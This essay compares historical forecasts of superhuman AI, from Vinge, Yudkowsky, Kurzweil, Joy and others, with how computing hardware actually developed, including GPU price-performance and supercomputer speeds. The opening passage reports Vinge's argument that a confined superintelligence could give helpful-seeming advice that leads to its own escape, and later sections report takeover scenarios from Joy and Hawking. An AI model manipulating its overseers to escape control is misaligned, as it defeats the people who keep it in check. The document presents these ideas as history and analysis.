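Vinge called the physical extinction of the human race one possibility, and perhaps not the scariest. His reasons have little to do with the date. He thought nobody could prevent such machines, because automation gives such a large economic and military advantage that a country that banned them would only ensure that someone else got them first. He also thought nobody could confine them. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have about 2,700 years to think for each day that passed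 for the masters, and could surely devise some helpful advice that would also lead to freedom. He expected built-in rules to fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competition would favour the dangerous models.

The date added urgency. Vinge wrote that he would sometimes be more comfortable if these events were a thousand years away instead of twenty. He had hoped that enhancing human intelligence would be a safer route, but in the end he was sure only that it gave people more options. He noted that humans evolved to compete to the death, so a mind that engineers designed from scratch might be gentler.

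### Yudkowsky's date of 2021

Yudkowsky later turned against Moravec's method, but he used a version of it in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001). He had published the first version of the essay in 1996, as a teenager. It opens with the question of what happens if computing speeds double every two years and AIs running on those computers do the research.

The answer is a short sum. Suppose a doubling takes two years of work. Once machines reach human equivalence, they need two years for the next doubling. They then think twice as fast, so two years of work takes them one calendar year, and the doubling after that takes six months:

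2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The machines' speed would become infinite four years after they reached human equivalence, unless physics set a limit. If they sped up continuously instead of in steps, the same assumptions would give about 2.9 years.

In a passage quoted by the blogger Papworth, Yudkowsky combined then-current computing speeds, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power, and reported that the numbers match in 2021. He added, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner." The essay went through several revisions, so the forecast may have been written after 1996. Read literally, 2021 is the year in which computers match the brain, and the runaway would end in 2025.

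This argument relies on the hardware curve up to human equivalence, and it assumes that raw processing power is enough to make an AI researcher. Its forecast for the four years after that depends on thinking being the only thing that takes time. Suppose instead that one year of every two-year cycle goes on building factories and testing chips, and that faster thinking doesn't shorten it. The doubling time then falls from two years to eighteen months, then to fifteen, and so on towards twelve but never below, so growth is faster than before but still only exponential.

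Yudkowsky had been hopeful about the outcome, but he later came to regard AI as a danger to everyone alive. He published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* on 1 December 2021, in the last month of the year his old essay had named. By then he had given up naming a date. He thought people could know that destroying the world was getting easier every year without being able to say when the emergency would come.

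### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The other forecasters assumed a constant doubling time, but Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that the doubling time itself was shrinking. He plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. On a logarithmic scale, his points curved upwards, whereas exponential growth would have made a straight line. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

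He explained the curve by two kinds of feedback. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so the more powerful computers are, the faster knowledge of how to build them accumulates. People also spend more on computing as it becomes more useful. In his model, V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N is total spending on computing:

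V = c₁ × W

rate of growth of W = c₂ × N × V

If spending stays constant, these equations produce exponential growth with a constant doubling time, like Moore's law. If spending grows exponentially too, the doubling time keeps getting shorter. Kurzweil called this double exponential growth. The solution he printed is wrong, since it has the square of time in the exponent, which describes a slower curve. But the equations do lead to a double exponential, and he fitted one to his data:

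calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This formula implies a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and eight months in 2049.

He estimated the brain's computing capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He then projected the year in which $1,000 would buy that capacity, and the year in which it would buy the capacity of ten billion brains, his figure for the human race. The table compares his dates with those that follow from the same starting point in 2000 if the doubling time stays constant.

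| Doubling time after 2000 | $1,000 buys one brain | $1,000 buys ten billion brains |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking, as in Kurzweil's formula | 2023 | 2049 |
| Constant at the formula's rate for 2000, about 14 months | 2027 | 2067 |
| 18 months | 2034 | 2084 |
| 24 months | 2045 | 2112 |

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns puts the date when computing matches a single human brain only four years earlier than a constant doubling time of 14 months would. That date depends much more on whether the fast pace of the late 1990s lasts. The law moves the date for matching the whole human race eighteen years earlier, and even more when compared with the slower rates.

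The 2023 date also depends on the kind of calculation Kurzweil counted. From 2000 onwards, he counted the kind that neural networks use, which he thought specialised circuits could do at least 100 times more cheaply than ordinary processors. He estimated that this advantage brought the date forward by about six years. Without it, his curve reaches the computing power of a human brain for $1,000 around 2029.

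Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, when the features of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. He argued that each method of building computers follows an S-curve of slow growth, fast growth and then a plateau, and that a new method takes over as the old one levels off. Integrated circuits were the fifth method in his series, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected three-dimensional circuits to be next, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes. The four earlier transitions are some evidence that a fifth will happen, but they don't show that it will come on time.

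### How Kurzweil got from hardware to 2029 and 2045

People remember Kurzweil's books, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), for the dates 2029 and 2045. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has said more than once that AI will match every human ability by 2029. By 2045, he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they have created. His singularity therefore differs from Vinge's, in which machines outpace people.

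Kurzweil accepted that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. His plan for the software was to copy the brain. Researchers would scan frozen brains in thin slices, improve their scanners with each generation, and eventually send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of living people. The researchers would work out each brain region's method and run it on faster hardware. His best example was Lloyd Watts's working model of part of the auditory system, which could locate and identify sounds. Kurzweil wrote that such models need about a thousandth as much computation as the neurons they replace.

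Kurzweil was also extrapolating on the software side, from the resolution of scanners. But he didn't expect the tiny robots, which he called the most practical way to capture every relevant detail, until about 2030. An AI that could do everything in 2029 would have to come from cruder scans or from programs that learned by other means. The six years between 2023 and 2029 look like an allowance for software, and nothing on the hardware curve determines how long that allowance should be. The curve determines even less about 2045, because it has no point at which growth turns into a rupture. Kurzweil himself said that the growth rate stays finite throughout and that the break exists only from the limited perspective of people today.

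He expected the result to be mainly good and called the singularity "the goal of our civilization", but he also discussed the dangers at length, especially self-replicating machines and engineered germs. He thought superhuman machines would use a trivial part of their intellectual power to look after biological people. He did not explain what would make them do so, apart from claiming that minds derived from human ones should still count as human.

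### Joy's thirty years

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in 1998 and came away worried. He had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but Kurzweil, an inventor he respected, argued that they might come soon. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) estimated that by 2030 manufacturers would be able to mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that this would make an intelligent robot possible by then.

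A millionfold gain in thirty years means one doubling every eighteen months, so Joy was using the popular version of Moore's law. He had given the same figure for 2029 in an October 1999 talk, printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). Both times he projected the curve thirty years ahead.

Joy said the machines would be powerful enough to realise the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec. Each would match a million good personal computers of 2000, or about 10¹⁵ instructions per second, which is ten times Moravec's estimate for the brain but only a twentieth of Kurzweil's. By Kurzweil's estimate, it would take twenty of these machines to match a brain, which hardly affects Joy's warning.

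Joy's forecast did depend on how long Moore's law would last. Until 1999, he believed it would run into physical limits around 2010. Ten years of growth at his rate would have made computers about 100 times as powerful, still a thousandfold short of Moravec's estimate. Then the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy concluded that the trend could continue for another thirty years. Most of the millionfold increase therefore depended on a technology that nobody had yet manufactured at scale.

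Joy made almost no forecast for software. He had designed processors and written parts of the Unix operating system, and he remarked that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, because software was so fragile. He took this experience as a reason to fear the result rather than to doubt the date, since people who struggle to make simple programs reliable will probably also make mistakes with a successor species. In the 1999 talk he had been much vaguer, saying that people might create AI that exceeds their own intelligence within the next century. His later move to "possible by 2030" was a judgement, and he offered little argument for it beyond computing power.

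Joy thought the danger came chiefly from self-replication. A robot, an engineered organism or a molecular machine could make copies of itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Unlike nuclear weapons, these technologies would require no rare materials or large plants, so a small group with the right knowledge could cause a catastrophe. He also quoted Moravec, who thought that in a completely free market robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Joy also took seriously a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician and murderer known as the Unabomber. In it, people hand over one decision after another because machines decide better, until they can't switch the machines off without destroying the society that depends on them. This scenario doesn't require the machines to rebel, and it doesn't depend on a particular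 date.

### Whether to give up the technology

Joy wanted people to give up developing certain technologies. Kurzweil wrote that audiences expected him to argue with Joy, but that he usually ended up defending Joy on the main point, that the technologies were feasible. The two men accepted much the same hardware forecast but disagreed about what people should do.

Kurzweil's case against broad bans was close to Vinge's. He argued that progress in one field depends on many others, that the economic rewards are too large for anyone to forgo, and that a ban would drive the work underground to the least responsible people. He supported narrower restrictions, such as a rule against building machines that can replicate in the natural environment. He cited computer viruses as a reassuring precedent, since they had done limited damage because programmers kept improving their defences. The precedent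 is weak for superhuman AI because the viruses were no smarter than the people defending against them, while Vinge warned of an opponent that could outthink everyone trying to contain it.

Joy quoted Kurzweil, the most prominent optimist of the group, as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Those odds allow for a risk of extinction that most people would find intolerable.

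### Hawking's comparison, and Legg's probabilities

In September 2001, the physicist Stephen Hawking compared the growth of computers with the pace of human biology in an interview with the German magazine *Focus*. Newspapers misquoted him. In the *Observer*, *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking* (Paton Walsh, 2001) quoted him as saying that computers double their performance every month, which would mean a four-thousandfold gain each year. Kurzweil's website then asked Hawking for his original words and published them in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001), which showed that he had said every eighteen months.

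Hawking argued that genetic engineering could improve people, but that each change takes about 18 years to show its effect. In that time, computers double their speed and memory twelve times, becoming about 4,000 times as powerful. He saw a "real danger" that they would develop intelligence and take over, and urged scientists to develop direct connections between brains and computers. Oxford Martin School's *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* records that he later repeated the comparison to the *Financial Times* and named Moore's law.

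Hawking gave no date, and his comparison isn't enough to work one out. His only evidence was a hardware trend, and the rest of his argument was judgement. The comparison shows that computers improve faster than genes do, but not how far computers still have to go or whether more speed and memory would produce intelligence.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, made a more careful forecast. By 2011 he was giving a probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AI, centred on 2028. Such a forecast explicitly allows a good chance of a later arrival. This also makes it harder to refute, since reaching the end of 2028 without human-level AI would count only slightly against it.

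### Lanier's objection about software

In the autumn of 2000, the computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier attacked a belief common among his colleagues, that computers were improving so fast that they would soon overwhelm people, perhaps around 2020. In *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000), he argued that computers could design their own successors only if someone first wrote software that could start the process, and that people had given "absolutely no evidence" of being able to do so. In his view, believers avoided this problem by assuming that some version of Darwinian evolution would make computers smart as they became fast.

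In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier argued that the believers had confused ideal computers with real ones. Real computers break for reasons that people can't always analyse, and programmers have to build on old code that they can't easily replace. Faster hardware doesn't remove these problems. Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law was steep enough to overcome them without further intellectual achievements that nobody could foresee. For him, the most important open question was whether software is unwieldy because of human error or because of its nature.

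In *One Half an Argument*, his reply on Edge, Kurzweil accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the tendency of people immersed in a field's current difficulties to underestimate where it is going. In 1985, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many dismissed the goal of finishing in fifteen years. But if the rate doubles every year, the whole job takes a little over thirteen years. Sceptics had underestimated the internet in the same way, by looking at the few thousand computers that joined each year and ignoring the doubling.

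These are good examples of people misjudging exponential growth, but they don't answer Lanier's objection. Geneticists knew how long the genome was and could count how much remained. Programmers had no such measure of progress to extrapolate, because nobody could say what fraction of a mind they had already written.

Kurzweil did give some figures for software. Speech recognition programs cost $5,000 in 1985 and handled 1,000 words, while those of 2000 cost $50 and handled 100,000. Words per dollar therefore rose ten-thousandfold, doubling every thirteen or fourteen months. But his table rates accuracy only as "poor", "fair" or "good". Faster processors also account for some of the gain, so it isn't clear how much the software itself improved.

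Lanier's *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) also questions whether such trends predict anything or only connect milestones that someone has picked. This objection applies most strongly to Kurzweil's broadest claim, that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade and that the twenty-first century would therefore see 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. He can only have got 20,000 by crediting each decade with the rate it reaches at its end. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800. Neither number means much, because progress in general has no unit. The hardware curve is less vulnerable to the objection because it tracks a measurable quantity, calculations per second per $1,000.

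Lanier was right that no amount of speed would make the programs of 2000 intelligent, and his demand for a new intellectual achievement was reasonable. He went too far in calling the whole enterprise of AI an intellectual mistake. He also assumed that people would have to write the crucial software, and gave little weight to methods that let programs learn from examples. With those methods, more computing power can produce better software.

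### Kapor's bet and the Turing test

In 2002 Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The bet tied Kurzweil's forecast, for the first time, to an event that outsiders could check by an agreed date.

Kurzweil could win the bet and still be wrong that AI would do everything people can, because a machine that passes for a person in conversation might be unable to run a laboratory or repair a roof.

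Lanier had already explained that he distrusted the test because a machine can pass it either by becoming more like a person or because the person has become more like a machine. His example was Americans who borrow money they don't need to raise their credit ratings, which are calculated by simple programs. He expected a program to win the annual prize for the Turing test within some years, but did not think this would prove it was intelligent. A strict test with expert judges would partly answer this objection, since the judges would have strong reasons not to lower their standards.

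### Allen and Greaves on understanding the brain

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves objected to Kurzweil's account of where the software would come from. They argued that the brain becomes more complicated to explain as scientists learn more about it, so each further step in understanding takes more work than the last.

Kurzweil's answer drew on an argument about the genome from the 2001 essay. He had put the human genome at about a billion bytes, most of them redundant, so the brain's initial design would fit into about a hundred million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time. The finished brain contains vastly more information, but he argued that it gets this by interacting with the world and that an artificial brain could do the same. Researchers would therefore need to understand only the design, which has many repeating patterns.

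The size of the genome does limit how long the recipe can be. It is much weaker evidence of how hard the recipe is to understand, because short instructions can have consequences that take decades to work out, and genes work only inside cells that already have the machinery to read them. In the same essay, Kurzweil described the brain as hundreds of specialised regions. Watts had modelled part of the system for one sense, so most of the work remained.

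Diminishing returns would also weaken the law of accelerating returns itself. Kurzweil's model assumes that computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, which he called conservative because separate inventions multiply each other's effects. If computing power instead rises with the square root of knowledge, doubling it takes four times as much knowledge. With constant spending, computing power then grows linearly, with no fixed doubling time. With exponentially rising spending, it grows exponentially, but the doubling time no longer shrinks. Kurzweil's twentieth-century data fit the optimistic assumption for hardware, but he had no comparable data for knowledge of the brain, so Allen and Greaves had the stronger argument, at least about the date. Their objection would no longer apply if developers could make capable AI without first understanding the brain.

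### The forecasts compared

The table separates forecasts of hardware from forecasts of AI. "Passed" means only that the year is over.

| Forecast | Event | Date | What determined the date | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Means to create superhuman intelligence | Within 30 years; surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 | Hardware trend, with little time for software | 2023 passed; range open |
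| Yudkowsky, 1996 to 2001 | Computers match the brain and a runaway begins | 2021 | Hardware trend | Passed |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | $1,000 buys one brain's computing power | 2023 | Accelerating hardware trend | Passed |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | $1,000 buys the computing power of all human brains | 2049 | Accelerating hardware trend | Open |
| Kurzweil, books and talks | AI does everything a person can | 2029 | Hardware trend, plus judgement about software | Open |
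| Kurzweil, books and talks | People multiply their intelligence a billionfold | 2045 | Mostly judgement | Open |
| Joy, 2000 | Intelligent robot possible | 2030 | Hardware trend, if molecular electronics extends it | Open |
| Hawking, 2001 | Computers develop intelligence and take over | None | No date given | Not testable |
| Kapor, 2002 | No machine passes the Turing test | By 2029 | A bet against Kurzweil's date | Open |
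| Legg, by 2011 | Human-level AI | Centred on 2028 | Judgement, expressed as probabilities | Open |

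## How computing hardware developed, against what was predicted

The forecasters of the 1990s expected computing power to keep doubling every twelve to eighteen months, and Kurzweil expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. The fastest supercomputers did double in power every twelve to eighteen months for about twenty years. The computation a fixed sum buys has doubled more slowly, roughly every two to two and a half years. Even that slower rate required a change in how chips work, because the old way of making them faster failed in the mid-2000s.

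### Dennard scaling and how it ended

Until then, engineers got faster processors almost automatically by making transistors smaller. In the early 1970s, *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, by Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, set out rules for shrinking a transistor to about a thousandth of a millimetre. In the resulting pattern, known as Dennard scaling, transistors need proportionally less power as they shrink, so a chip can run faster without overheating.

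A transistor uses energy each time it switches. In slides for a 2020 talk, the computer architect John Hennessy (2020) gives its power as

power = frequency × C × V²

where C is the capacitance, which determines how much charge each switch has to move, and V is the voltage. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension and the voltage to 0.7 of their previous values. C falls to 0.7 and V² to 0.49, so one switch takes about a third of the energy. The smaller transistor can also switch 1.4 times as often, so its power falls to 0.49. Its area falls to 0.49 as well. Twice as many transistors therefore fit on the same chip, each runs 1.4 times as fast, and the chip gets no hotter.

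That makes about 2.8 times as much work for the same power. A keynote speaker quoted by insideHPC, a supercomputing news site, gave the same figure for the gain in performance per watt from each generation of chips while voltages were still falling. He said the gain per generation has been about 1.3 times since then.

Voltages stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor that runs on a lower voltage must also switch on at a lower voltage, and then it no longer switches off completely. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Dennard's Law*, the original paper ignored leakage, which was negligible for much of the industry's history but now wastes nearly as much power as switching uses. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) reports that engineers had difficulty getting the voltage below one volt, and that the insulating layer inside the transistor leaked badly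 once it was less than seven atoms thick.

The same article dates the end of rising clock speeds to 2007, when manufacturers redesigned that layer with new materials such as hafnium oxide. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that the silicon technology of the day would reach its physical limit in about 2007. He got the year right, but he expected some new technology to keep computing power growing as before.

With clock speeds stuck, manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores speed up only work that programmers can divide among them. If a program spends a tenth of its time on steps that must happen in order, no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Hennessy credits this limit, called Amdahl's law, with ending the "easy" multicore era.

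Graphics processors, or GPUs, take the division of work much further. They have thousands of simple cores that carry out the same instruction on different data. Companies designed them to draw images, but neural networks consist mostly of multiplications of large tables of numbers, which can be split among cores just as well. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia adapted its chips to this work. In 2006 the company replaced separate graphics units with one kind of general core. It added hardware for 16-bit numbers in 2016, and in 2017 it added units that multiply whole small tables, performing 64 multiplications and additions per clock cycle.

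Bostrom anticipated the general direction of hardware development in 1998, when he argued that brain-like computation is highly parallel, so many moderately fast processors would be enough if engineers connected them. The fastest supercomputer of 2026, a Chinese machine called LineShine, runs its cores at 1.55 GHz, compared with 1.4 GHz for a machine that ranked seventh in the world in June 2005. Nearly all the progress in between came from using more processors and getting more out of each clock cycle.

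This kind of progress takes more power and money than the old kind. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's best datacenter GPU of 2025 uses two to three times as much power as the best server processors from Intel and AMD, and costs almost five times as much.

### The announcements that Moore's law was ending

Moore's law in the strict sense continued after Dennard scaling ended, because transistors were still shrinking. In 2015 Intel said its doubling time had lengthened to about two and a half years. In 2016 the chip industry's international planning group stopped organising its roadmap around Moore's law, and many commentators said the law had ended.

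Component counts kept growing. Nvidia's leading datacenter GPU had about 15 billion transistors in 2016 and 208 billion in 2024, a doubling every 2.1 years, which is close to the rate Moore forecast in 1975. But the 2024 GPU joins two pieces of silicon because, as Del Sozzo and colleagues explain, Nvidia's chips had come close to the largest area that manufacturing equipment can print in one piece. Each piece has about 104 billion transistors, so the count per piece doubled every 2.9 years.

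Moore's original claim was about the cost of components as well as their number. Hennessy's slides show the cost per transistor falling more slowly, which is stronger evidence against the law than the component counts are. The law was therefore weakening in 2016 but had not ended, and anyone who took the announcements to mean that computers would stop improving was wrong.

### How fast price-performance has improved

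Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, compiled several estimates of how fast price-performance has grown in *Trends in GPU price-performance* and added its own. The economist William Nordhaus found in 2001 that instructions per second per dollar doubled every 1.6 years. AI Impacts found a tenfold improvement every 7.7 years since 1940. For GPUs alone, its 2019 study found doubling times from 1.8 to 4.4 years, depending on the type of arithmetic. Epoch AI considered that study unreliable because it had only nine data points.

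Epoch's dataset has 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Their 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. For the 26 GPUs that researchers commonly used for machine learning, it doubled a little faster, every 2.07 years, but Epoch suspected this was because researchers had started buying better GPUs.

Its latest edition uses a different method. Epoch AI weighted the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by how much buyers spent on them. By this measure, performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years.

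| Estimate | Data | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 2001 | Processors, instructions per second per dollar | 1.6 years |
| Grace, 2015 | Computing prices, tenfold cheaper about every four years | 1.2 years |
| AI Impacts, 2019 | Processors since 1940 | 2.3 years |
| AI Impacts, 2019 | GPUs, 32-bit arithmetic | 4.4 years |
| AI Impacts, 2019 | GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic | 3.0 years, or 1.8 with combined multiply-and-add instructions |
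| Epoch AI | 470 GPUs, 2006 to 2021, 32-bit arithmetic | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, latest edition | AI chips sold, 2023 to 2025, all number formats | 1.7 years |

The newest figure covers only twelve quarters, so it is weak evidence of a return to the old pace. Its confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 2.3 years. Performance per dollar barely changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Over a longer period, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs doubled every 1.43 years and their release prices every 5.03 years. Together, these rates imply that performance per dollar doubled about every two years.

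Over fifteen years, the 1990s doubling time of eighteen months gives a thousandfold improvement, but Epoch's doubling time of 2.46 years gives only about a seventyfold one.

### When the fastest supercomputers passed the thresholds

Twice a year, the TOP500 project ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations, a test called Linpack. It lists the speed each machine achieved and its theoretical peak, the speed it would reach if every part were busy all the time.

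*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* states in a footnote that supercomputers reached ten trillion operations per second (10¹³) in 2008, just in time for Moravec's forecast of 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator had passed that speed six years earlier, with a measured 35.9 trillion in June 2002, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004*. Its predecessor in first place, IBM's ASCI White, had a theoretical peak of 12.3 trillion but a measured speed of 4.9 trillion, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2000 to November 2001*.

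The footnote's claim could still be right if it meant a supercomputer costing $10 million, as Moravec's forecast did. The US government ordered ASCI White for $85 million. If prices halved every eighteen months to two years, a $10 million machine of that speed became possible somewhere between 2005 and 2008. But the footnote doesn't mention a price, and Moravec's forecast is correct with or without the price limit.

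Supercomputers next passed Bostrom's low estimate of the brain's power, 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) operations per second, within the 2004 to 2008 range he had forecast. IBM's BlueGene/L had a measured speed of 70.7 trillion in November 2004. TOP500's *June 2005* (2005) lists it at 136.8 trillion, after its owners had doubled its size.

For his high estimate, 10¹⁷, he had forecast 2015 to 2024. China's Sunway TaihuLight passed that figure in June 2016 in theoretical peak speed, at 125 quadrillion, but its measured speed was 93 quadrillion. The American machine Summit passed it on measured speed two years later, with 122 quadrillion in TOP500's *June 2018* (2018). Bostrom's separate forecast from 2000, that computers would reach this speed before 2019, came true six months before its deadline. This was partly luck, because the IBM machine he had started from fell far short of its planned speed, and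 supercomputers then made up the difference by doubling faster than he had assumed.

From Bostrom's starting point in December 1997 to Summit in June 2018, the speed of the fastest supercomputer doubled about every 15 months, in the middle of his range. Growth has since slowed to one doubling every 23 months. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine, which ranked first, has a measured speed of 2.2 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second, 18 times Summit's speed eight years earlier.

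Supercomputer speeds could grow faster than computing per dollar because governments bought bigger machines. BlueGene/L drew 0.7 megawatts in 2005, and Summit drew 8.8 megawatts in 2018. LineShine draws about 42 megawatts, according to Associated Press' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest for first time* (2026). The record for measured speed rose about 900-fold between 2005 and 2018. At Epoch's rate of improvement in GPU price-performance, the same money would have bought only about 40 times as much computing in 2018 as in 2005. Bostrom's dates were right, but a machine of constant cost would have missed the later ones.

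### What a thousand dollars buys

Moravec and Kurzweil made the harder forecast, since they predicted how much computing power a set price would buy. Their forecasts can be tested against Epoch AI's latest data. Because AI chips work with numbers of different lengths, Epoch multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second.

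Moravec forecast that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 2020s. A thousand dollars in the late 1990s is worth about $2,000 in 2025 money. That sum bought 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations per second, or 1.75 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. On this measure, hardware reached the forecast level around the end of 2024.

A GPU sold to home users gives much the same result as a fraction of a datacenter GPU, which nobody can buy. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, which went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, can perform at most about 10¹⁴ operations per second on 32-bit numbers. Moravec was counting ordinary instructions, though, and a GPU gets near its peak only on work that divides into many identical pieces. The vision programs on which he based his estimate mostly do work of that kind.

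His forecast was also right for most of the period it covered. Grace compared his 1997 graph with prices in 2015 and found that computing cost about $3 per billion operations per second, while the graph implied $1, so hardware was less than two doublings behind.

In 1988, Moravec predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach 10¹³ operations per second by 2030, which proved too cautious. Epoch calculates that Nvidia's newest chip is 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016. By that ratio, the P100 was already within a factor of two of Moravec's target after adjusting for inflation, so chips must have passed the target before 2020.

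Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023, but at the end of 2025 it bought less than a hundredth of that, even after adjusting for inflation. His formula for accelerating growth gives about 10¹⁷ for the end of 2025, roughly 600 times too much. AI chips have the specialised neural-network circuits he was counting on, and Epoch's figures include them, so a lack of such circuits doesn't explain the shortfall. If price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 to 2.5 years, $1,000 will buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second between 2037 and 2042.

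The table applies the same method to two other forecasts. Joy expected personal computers to be a million times as powerful in 2030 as they were in 2000. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a million dollars would buy enough computing for their spiking-neuron emulation of a brain. They got 2019 using the price trend for supercomputers and 2042 using the trend for ordinary computers. Dates after 2026 are extrapolations.

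| Forecast | Predicted date | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: 10¹³ in a $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | Any price: peak 2000, measured 2002. At $10 million: about 2005 to 2008 | Right |
| Bostrom, 1998: 10¹⁴ in the fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | Measured June 2005 | Right |
| Bostrom, 1998: 10¹⁷ in the fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | Peak June 2016, measured June 2018 | Right |
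| Bostrom, 2000: 10¹⁷ in the fastest supercomputer | Before 2019 | Peak June 2016, measured June 2018 | Right |
| Moravec, 1988: 10¹³ for $1,000 | By 2030 | Before 2020 | At least ten years too late |
| Moravec, 1998: 10¹⁴ for $1,000 | 2020s | About the end of 2024 | Right |
| Kurzweil, 2001: 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | 2023 | Perhaps 2037 to 2042 | 14 to 19 years too early |
| Joy, 2000: personal computer at about 10¹⁵ | 2030 | Perhaps 2030 to 2032 | Right, or up to two years too early |
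| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008: 10¹⁸ for $1 million | 2019 or 2042 | Perhaps 2031 to 2033 | One too early, the other too late |

### Why the results depend on the measure

All these assessments count every operation equally, although Linpack uses 64-bit numbers and the $1,000 comparisons mostly use 16-bit ones. Low precision seems fair for a comparison with the brain, because Bostrom assumed that a signal between neurons carries only about five bits. But using low precision also makes recent hardware look better, because chip makers have focused on improving low-precision performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's 64-bit performance doubled only every 2 to 3.8 years, depending on the chips they counted.

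Gains from reducing precision also run out, because there isn't much further to go below four bits. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, which is a doubling every 13 months. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this "Huang's law" compares 16-bit results on old chips with 4-bit results on new ones, which makes progress look nearly twice as fast as they found it to be. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) avoids this problem by counting only 32-bit operations, but leaves out the formats that AI developers use most.

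The choice between peak and measured speed matters less. It shifts the date when computers reached 10¹³ operations per second by about a year and a half, and the date for 10¹⁷ by two years. Bostrom's forecasts hold up on either measure.

Memory is a more serious problem for the hardware forecasts. The Linpack benchmark lets a processor do many operations on each number it fetches, but many real programs spend most of their time waiting for data. TOP500 also publishes results for the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark, which tests performance on that kind of program. In TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), LineShine comes first with 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, one percent of its Linpack speed. No supercomputer on the list has reached 10¹⁷ operations per second by this measure, although the latest date Bostrom gave for reaching that speed was 2024.

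A brain simulation may be limited by how fast a computer can read its memory. On Bostrom's figures, the brain has 5 × 10¹⁴ connections, each carrying 100 signals a second. If a computer stores one byte for each connection and has to fetch it for every signal, it must move 5 × 10¹⁶ bytes a second. In 1998 Bostrom concluded that processing speed would be a bottleneck before memory, partly because computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. But he considered only the amount of memory, not how fast a computer can read it. The ratio has also changed since then. At the rates Del Sozzo and colleagues found, the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rises about 130-fold over a decade, while the size and speed of their memory rise about eightfold. Running many copies of the same mind at once would ease the problem, because the computer could fetch the byte for each connection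 once and use it for every copy.

According to Epoch's figures, a single Nvidia H100 GPU cost about $26,000 in 2025 and performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers at its peak, ten times Moravec's estimate for the brain. A hundred H100s match Bostrom's high estimate and cost $2.6 million, not counting the equipment that connects them. Bostrom had thought AI laboratories might have to wait until 2034 for that much computing power.

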